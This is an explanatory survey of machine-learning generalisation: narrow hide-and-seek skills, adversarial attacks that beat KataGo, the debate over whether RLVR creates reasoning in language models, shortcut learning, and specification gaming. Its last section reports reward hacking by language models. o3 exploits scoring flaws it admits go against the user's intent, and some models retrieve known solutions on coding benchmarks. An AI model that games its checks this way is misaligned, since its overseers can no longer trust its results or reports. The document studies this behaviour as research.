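The researchers tested whether the agents had learned skills they could use elsewhere by training them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on two tasks that involved locking boxes and remembering places, and on one that involved putting boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at tracking how many boxes had gone behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than those that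 started from scratch.

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI concludes that they have the skill but can't use it in other contexts, even after a small amount of further training. The test was somewhat harsh, since the researchers replaced the network's final layer with an untrained one before each task, and the agents had to relearn how to turn what they knew into actions. But this applied to every task, and agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. What the agents learned about boxes seems to have been closely tied to the game.

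### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Superhuman Go programs also turned out to have narrow limits, even in the game they had trained for. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero had, but with some hand-written features and additional training targets. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of the program and could consult its network to predict KataGo's replies, but couldn't see the weights.

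Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo then lost the points for territory that still had a few of the adversary's stones in it. This is weak evidence of a gap in KataGo's knowledge of Go, because two human players would normally agree that those stones were dead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule, even when KataGo searched very deeply:

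| Simulations per move by KataGo | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

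The adversary beat KataGo, the world's strongest public Go program, in 97% of games, but it is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. Its win rate against KataGo is therefore a misleading measure of its general skill at Go. Its stated objective was to beat KataGo, and it learned very little else. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

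But those programs have the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to carry out the attack himself by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which he gave it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the attack on several more programs, so KataGo's hand-written features are unlikely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate team whose attack on a copy of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the copy played without search.

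The likely cause is that self-play trains a network on the positions that strong, similar players reach, and such players probably seldom let a big ring get into danger. KataGo could therefore learn a way of judging a group's safety that works on nearly every shape it meets but fails on rings. The effect of further training supports this explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo using only 32 simulations per move.

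But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way. KataGo had apparently learned to deal with one form of the attack but not with rings in general. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the attack require too much computation to find.

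KataGo still beats professionals, but its losses to the adversary show that a win rate measures a program's ability only against the kinds of opponents it has played. This limit matters a great deal when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses, but not for most purposes, because ordinary opponents don't play like the adversary.

### Whether people have the same weakness

One could reply that people have blind spots too. Strong players fall into prepared traps, and no human champion has faced an opponent that practised for millions of games against an exact copy of them. An adversary that trained against a copy of Lee Sedol might well find a way to beat him regularly. This is a good reason not to treat a blind spot as proof that a player lacks the ability to play Go, because perhaps nobody would meet that standard.

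The comparison is less convincing for what happens after the first loss. A person who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably count such a group's remaining empty neighbours more carefully in the next game. Even an amateur can do this, because the rule for capturing a group is the same whatever its shape. KataGo's weights don't change between games, so it can lose the same way indefinitely. Even after five months of training on such positions, it was still vulnerable to a variation of the attack.

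## Whether rewarding correct answers creates reasoning ability

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so it learned which moves were good from its training games. A language model trained with RLVR starts from a base model already trained on text that includes textbooks, worked solutions and forum posts in which people notice and correct their own mistakes. If its scores then rise, the rewards may have created a new ability or only made an existing one easier to bring out.

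### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Much of this debate goes back to one experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without worked examples. They prompted the model to reason first, then answer, and to mark off the two parts. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping to this format. A program compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programming answers on test cases.

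The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, so the model generated about 5.3 million answers.

Guo and colleagues deliberately did not prescribe how the model should reason. They suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored, and argued that a model trained to copy human solutions can't do better than its examples. They also chose not to grade the reasoning with a neural network, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

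On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The model's answers became much longer, and it checked results, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often, which the researchers call an "aha moment".

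The printed example of an "aha moment" is less impressive than the name suggests. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides and rearranges, then writes that it has had an aha moment and starts again. It repeats the same steps, and the excerpt stops before showing whether starting again helped.

The longer answers are also weak evidence of better reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute them to the model's own adaptation, but after 8,200 steps they doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy jumped. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in the GRPO formula, which divides the update for each answer by the answer's length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens earn the same penalty, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth as much of it, so training discourages long wrong answers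 less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

Accuracy did rise, but the starting average of 15.6% doesn't show how many problems the base model could already have solved with more attempts.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek hoped that unrestricted training would produce new reasoning capabilities, but they conclude that base models already have substantial "potential" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlock it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the training questions came from unknown sources, so outsiders can't easily use the training data to determine whether training created the reasoning ability or unlocked it.

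### Where the checking came from

DeepSeek published the base model, so other researchers could test it. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 competition-style problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote about an awkward silence and about overthinking, then started again with a correct formula. R1-Zero's answers included such reflections more often, but the ones that did were not necessarily more accurate.

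Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, cite several studies that found reflective behaviour in base models, including one by Gandhi and colleagues. They then traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs starting from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not take its place.

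The word comes from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, it occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining. A later stage of next-word prediction, on data that included written-out reasoning, raised this to 4 times per 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 13.

Rewards can make a habit that the base model already has more frequent, which is probably why R1-Zero came to write "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues found one exception, a model that began to write the word during reinforcement learning although its base model almost never had. They suspect that the habit was latent in that base model too.

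The study counts words, so it can miss checking that a model does without mentioning it. But it does show that the "aha moment" is separate from the gain in accuracy, since large gains occurred without the word. Finding the word in a base model is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could already achieve those gains.

### Gains from the format

Some gains in accuracy have nothing to do with reasoning. A base model may fail a test because the prompt doesn't look like the start of a solution. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that many groups have used to repeat DeepSeek's experiment. It solved none of the MATH-500 problems with DeepSeek's prompt, 50.6% with its own developers' prompt, and 69.0% with only the question.

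A team that began with DeepSeek's prompt could therefore report a gain of 69 points from reinforcement learning without the model getting any better at mathematics. According to Liu and colleagues, a badly matched prompt destroys the model's reasoning ability, and training then rebuilds it. They suspect that Qwen's developers trained the model on questions joined to their answers, which would make it much closer to a finished assistant than the term "base model" suggests.

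Even a reward unrelated to correctness might produce such a gain. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved a lot on MATH-500 when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while other model families gained little. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the models already had. This could be a usually successful method that Qwen models already use. Contamination could also explain the gain, since MATH-500 is drawn from a collection published in 2021, three years before Qwen2.5, and its problems and answers may be in the training data.

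These results are a good reason to distrust any claim about RLVR that depends only on Qwen models and older tests. They don't show that a model learns nothing from correct rewards, since it can gain from both.

### Giving the base model more attempts

The most direct way to find out what a base model can already do is to let it try many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. Most of the trained mathematics models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RLVR to many base models.

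The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

In a run of their own, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

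| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it could solve about 40 fewer problems when given 256 attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. Training maximises the average reward, so the large gain on the first problem outweighs the loss of the second.

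The starting models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of 51 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same Qwen model. Their figures show that RLVR more than doubled pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256, with some loss when training went on for longer. They write that base models overtake the trained ones on every test, but on MATH-500 all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six were also marginally ahead on the 821 competition problems. These differences amount to a few problems and could easily be chance.

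Some correct answers here may also be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the GSM8K word problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and its reasoning was correct at least once on 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with correct reasoning at least once on 23. For AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one.

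Human readers can be generous, though. One of the two AIME solutions that the researchers print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, and most teachers would give it much of the credit, but a strict grader would not call the solution correct. The other printed solution has no such problem.

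Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to each token of the trained model's answers. The answers resembled those the base model already tends to write. This is suggestive, but the comparison covered only two problems.

### Imitation and games as comparisons

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. They conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns, whereas RLVR stays within what the base model can already do.

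The contrast is convincing for the small model, but it doesn't explain how the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, got those patterns. They could have come from its much larger base model, from the demonstrations DeepSeek added when it made R1, or from reinforcement learning.

In Go, reinforcement learning did produce strategies that the program didn't start with. Yue and colleagues think language models differ because they have far more possible actions. A Go program that plays at random still finishes games, and one side wins each game. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof and earn a reward. It needs pretraining to make correct answers likely enough to reward. But pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to familiar text, and most attempts that depart from it are nonsense and earn nothing.

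If this is right, more varied attempts should help. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as k grew. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's also closed only part of the gap. A penalty for moving away from the base model lowered pass@k at k = 128, which is surprising because one would expect a model that stays close to its starting point to keep more of its old solutions.

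### Training that reaches new problems

Several groups have argued that RLVR can do more than this. To account for lucky answers, Wen and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the result, and concluded that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. Later papers disagree about which side this finding supports. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as a more optimistic view of RLVR, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* lists it among studies that describe RLVR as bringing out existing abilities. Both readings are possible, because a model can come to reason correctly more often without solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

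ProRL reported that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve. Yuan and colleagues argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones. For example, a model that can reverse a word and double its letters might learn to do one after the other. On this view, combining skills is itself a skill that the base model lacked.

Cai and colleagues start from the reason ordinary RLVR gets stuck, which is that a model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers are wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p and training samples G independent answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is

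1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model generates eight answers to a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is about 94% for a problem it solves 30% of the time, but only 2% for one it solves 0.24% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its range.

Their remedy is a curriculum. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find problems the model could only just solve or only just failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate those solutions. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the whole procedure twice with newly chosen problems.

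Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on a total of 538 test problems. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved.

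This is good evidence that a model's range can grow, but it doesn't clearly show that rewards caused the growth. The teacher's solutions demonstrated how to solve exactly the kind of problem that the models couldn't solve. Cai and colleagues compare the full curriculum with ordinary RLVR and with no training, so their results don't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the rewards that followed. The effect was large for so few demonstrations, which suggests that they helped the models reach some correct answers that the rewards could then reinforce, but did not supply the whole ability.

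The tests may also have understated the starting models' ability. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Kou and colleagues measured 66.5% for its base model and 84.9% for the finished version. Some of the improvement could therefore come from removing an obstacle such as an awkward format. The one-attempt scores also differ between tables (63.9% and 46.1% for the same trained model on MATH-500), so the results for 256 attempts are more reliable.

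The effect of ordinary RLVR varied by model. On the 2025 AIME, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 20% to 10%. Ten percentage points is only three problems on this test, but the two models' scores also moved in opposite directions on MATH-500. The claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve is therefore too general, even for models of the same size.

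### Learning single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Zhilin Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that practises only single steps can then solve longer problems that it could not solve before. They used no demonstrations or familiar mathematics.

Wang and colleagues made up four systems of symbols, each with a rule for combining two items. In one, each item is three letters, and the model adds two items place by place, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The others use coded journeys forwards and backwards, knitting instructions in which neighbouring opposites cancel, and turns of a Rubik's cube. They chose these systems because the exact tasks would not be in any training data, though the letter and journey systems are ordinary arithmetic in a different notation.

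One study trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters with GRPO for 100 steps. All 12,800 training problems needed only one operation, so the models were never rewarded for doing one operation after another. The 800 test problems needed two to five operations.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* classifies whether a model can solve a problem by the probability p that a single attempt succeeds. The model cannot solve the problem if p is below about 0.023. This threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 failures in a row, one can be about 95% confident that p is no higher than 3/128. The model can solve the problem if p is at least 0.125, or at least one success in eight attempts on average. Values in between count as transitional.

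The starting models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. Training moved 22.6% of these problems past the threshold for the "can" group, and the average success rate on that 22.6% rose from 0% to about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain by treating the chance of solving a problem as the product of the success rates on its steps. The same multiplication makes exact-match scores climb steeply. Raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from 0.24% to about 17%. To test this explanation, they measured accuracy on each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the previous step. In the trained models, the product of these accuracies correlated with accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

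Practising single steps also made the rewards more useful, because a model learns from a group of answers when some are right and some are wrong. A model that succeeds at 30% of steps gets this mixture in 94% of groups of eight when it practises single steps, but in only 2% when it practises the whole five-step problem.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had done well before, while Qwen lost much less. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where models could no longer solve some problems after training, particular skills declined even as the average reward rose.

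The experiment shows that rewarding a model for simple tasks can make it reliable at harder ones it was never rewarded for. It is weaker evidence that the training created a new kind of reasoning. No training problem required the models to use one result in the next operation, so they could probably already do that. The training made them more accurate at each step.

### Where "can" begins

The step from 0.24% to 17% looks like the step from "cannot" to "can", and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* presents it that way. It says that at 0.24% a model will in practice have no successes in 128 attempts. The pass@k formula gives a different picture:

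| Success rate on each step | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 2% | 27% | 92% |
| 70% | 17% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on their hardest tests, so they would very probably have counted this problem as one the base model could solve, and would have described the improvement to 17% as more efficient sampling. Wang and colleagues call the same improvement a new capability.

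The formal threshold widens the disagreement further. A problem that a model solves 2% of the time counts as one it "cannot" solve, since 0.02 is less than 0.023. Yet the model has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. For problems like these, the two groups disagree only about how often a model has to succeed before we say that it can solve the problem.

It seems better to report the success rate and the number of attempts allowed than to decide whether to say that training "creates" the ability. Before training, the model needs about 285 attempts to have an even chance of solving the five-step problem. After training, it needs 4. For someone with a program that checks answers, training therefore cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 70.

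Definitions can't settle other parts of the dispute, such as how low a model's initial success rate was on the problems it learned to solve. Zero successes in 128 attempts is consistent with a success rate of 0.24% or one thousands of times lower. If the model got each of the five steps right only 5% of the time, it would need about 2.2 million attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once. Yue and colleagues point out that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so they consider only realistic numbers of attempts. By that standard, a model that went from one success in millions of attempts to one in six would have gained an ability.

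Researchers could check whether the starting model was already able to solve the problems it later learned by sampling it many thousands of times on just those problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and the curriculum study made only 128 or 256 attempts per problem, which is too few to distinguish problems the model rarely solves from those that are practically impossible for it. The 226 problems in the curriculum study may well include both kinds.

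It is also an empirical question whether rewards alone can lead a model to methods that are absent from its base model's attempts, or only to more accurate use of methods already there. The single-step experiment shows only more accurate use. Yuan and colleagues' claim about combining skills comes closer to showing new methods, and the distillation and curriculum results show that a model can acquire new methods when a teacher supplies them. So far, there is much weaker evidence that rewarding correct answers produces new methods in language models than that rewarding wins produces them in Go.

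### Larger models and longer training

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training was also short, lasting 100 steps in the single-step experiment and 450 in the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained for 10,400 steps from a base model with more than 600 billion parameters.

Some of the findings should apply to models of any size because they follow from arithmetic. A group of answers that are all wrong provides no reward signal in a large model either, and long problems still require every step to be right. Large models also probably inherit much of their reasoning style from their training text, since DeepSeek-V3 Base already wrote "wait" before it was trained with rewards.

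The finding that RLVR stays within the base model's range is less likely to carry over unchanged to larger models and longer training runs. A larger base model solves more problems occasionally, so training has more correct answers to reinforce. A long run can also advance in stages. Once a model solves a five-step problem 17% of the time, about 77% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, and it can start to learn from that problem. It may then begin to solve ten-step problems occasionally. After enough stages, the trained model could solve problems that its base model would need an impractical number of attempts to solve, even though no single stage went far beyond what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model, and they suggest that models might learn more by acting in an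 environment over many turns than by answering in one go.

R1-Zero is the best public example of large-scale training without demonstrations, but Guo and colleagues report its progress on AIME by its average accuracy and the accuracy of its most common answer. Neither measures how many of the problems DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, would have solved at least once in 1,000 attempts per problem.

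Outsiders can't make this comparison for the newest systems. To find out whether training created the ability behind GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems, someone would have to give its base model the same problems many times, and OpenAI hasn't released that model. The test would also be expensive, since 1,000 attempts at a single problem would cost about $250,000 at the price of Astra's proof of problem 126.

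## Strategies that meet the stated objective but not the intended one

Training can give a system a new ability other than the one its designers wanted, because an outcome reward is the same for every method that reaches the same result.

### Rules with the same score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, position or the number of white pixels.

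Suppose each correct answer earns one point. Perfect versions of these rules would all earn 100 points on 100 training pictures, and 100 more on new pictures of the same kind. They give different results only when somebody changes the pictures:

| Test pictures | Shape | Position | White pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects in random positions | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
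| Objects of random sizes | 100% | 100% | about 50% |

In training, the network scores equally well using shape or position, so what it learns depends on which rule is easier for it to learn. This network learned position, and once the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, would have ruled out this solution. Which rule is easier therefore depends on the network as well as the task. It also depends partly on chance, as with the networks that learned different rules for forming questions because their random seeds differed.

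An unintended rule can be much easier to learn than the intended one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. In one experiment, researchers wanted networks that could learn from experience which objects were food and which were poison. Without realising it, they always alternated food and poison. The best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating.

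Those networks had almost no internal connections. The intended strategy requires remembering something about each object, whereas alternating requires remembering only what happened last. Shuffling the objects solved the problem, because a network that alternates is right about half the time when the order is random.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise one on a beach.

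Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. If nine in ten scans from one hospital showed pneumonia and one in ten from another did, a program that recognised only the hospital could be right 90% of the time.

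Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its score. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it doesn't show that every high score comes from a shortcut. Finding out requires testing the system on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps, because cows stand on grass in large photo collections too.

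### Reward hacking

A system that relies on a shortcut stops scoring well when the test changes so that the shortcut no longer works. In *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, the system scores well without doing the intended task, because the score is a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players are supposed to finish the race quickly but earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. More training on the same score would not have corrected this, since completing the course normally earned fewer points.

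Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 such cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object.

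Lehman and colleagues report similar results from digital evolution. When simulated creatures were scored on their average speed over ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and fall over instead of walking. In another case, a program that repairs software had to fix a sorting routine so that it passed tests checking whether its output was in order. The program made the routine return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

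These collections show that reward hacking happens with many kinds of search and score, and the examples include the physics exploits in hide-and-seek. We can't use the collections to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because the researchers chose cases for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They think exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

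### Goal misgeneralisation

Even a correct reward can leave open which goal an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

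In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same points. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent remains capable in the new setting but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its designers specified.

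When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in new levels. An agent that always went right would now miss some rewards, so going for the coin earned more reward during training. The 2023 paper *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* reports a method that led an agent to the coin without any reward information from the new levels, although the agent kept learning in them.

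An agent can fail this way while its abilities remain intact. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it lost this ability and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points, so it scored worse than if it had stood still.

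Shah and colleagues require that the system could also do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, because otherwise its failure might just be a lack of ability. The description "go right" predicts what the agent does, but they do not claim that the agent has desires or represents a goal internally. Several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was heading for the wall next to the coin instead, and ran further tests that favoured "go right".

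Sometimes the training data don't determine the right behaviour. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of trials. If the designers wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Fixing the boat's behaviour requires changing what earns points, while fixing the CoinRun agent's behaviour requires training on more varied levels with the same reward.

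### Cheating by current language models

The systems in those earlier experiments had no representation of what their designers wanted, and the racing program had no concept of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that such ignorance no longer explains this behaviour in language models. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found OpenAI's o3 model exploiting flaws in how METR scored programming tasks. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

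On some other tasks, o3 said its exploits were acceptable. Its later explanations of its behavior may also be as unreliable as Claude's explanation of how it adds. But METR found similar reasoning in samples of what o3 wrote before acting, so ignorance of the user's wishes is an unlikely explanation for many of these cases.

Instructions against reward hacking made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the research institute MIRI, reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs per prompt. The model planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but an instruction that worked well would have produced a clear drop.

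How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often models took unintended routes through tasks that involved using tools. Rogero also reports METR's results on MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks, and an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a company that makes coding software. The figures vary enormously:

| Test | Model | How often it cheated |
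|---|---|---|
| METR's HCAST tasks | o3 | 0.7% of runs |
| One task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | o3 | Every run |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| Early version of MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried in about 80% of attempts |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of successful solutions |

These rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. The cheating rate was 0% for one version of Claude and about 80% for the next version on a different test, which is a good reason not to treat the rate as a fixed trait of a model or a company.

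The last row affects how to read coding scores. Cursor's auditor, itself an AI model, judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This differs from contamination, where the answer is already in the model's weights. If a model scored 80% and 63% of its successes came from retrieval, it would have worked out solutions to only about 30% of the problems. Its ability could be higher than 30%, because it might have solved some of the others if no copy had been available.

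Models seem more likely to look for an existing answer when a task is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models 20 hard tasks from large software projects in an environment designed to contain no copy of the answers. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui concludes that this is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. The study is small, and Gui accepts that some of the actions it counted can have innocent explanations, but the pattern is plausible because a model has less to gain from looking for an answer when it can easily solve the problem.

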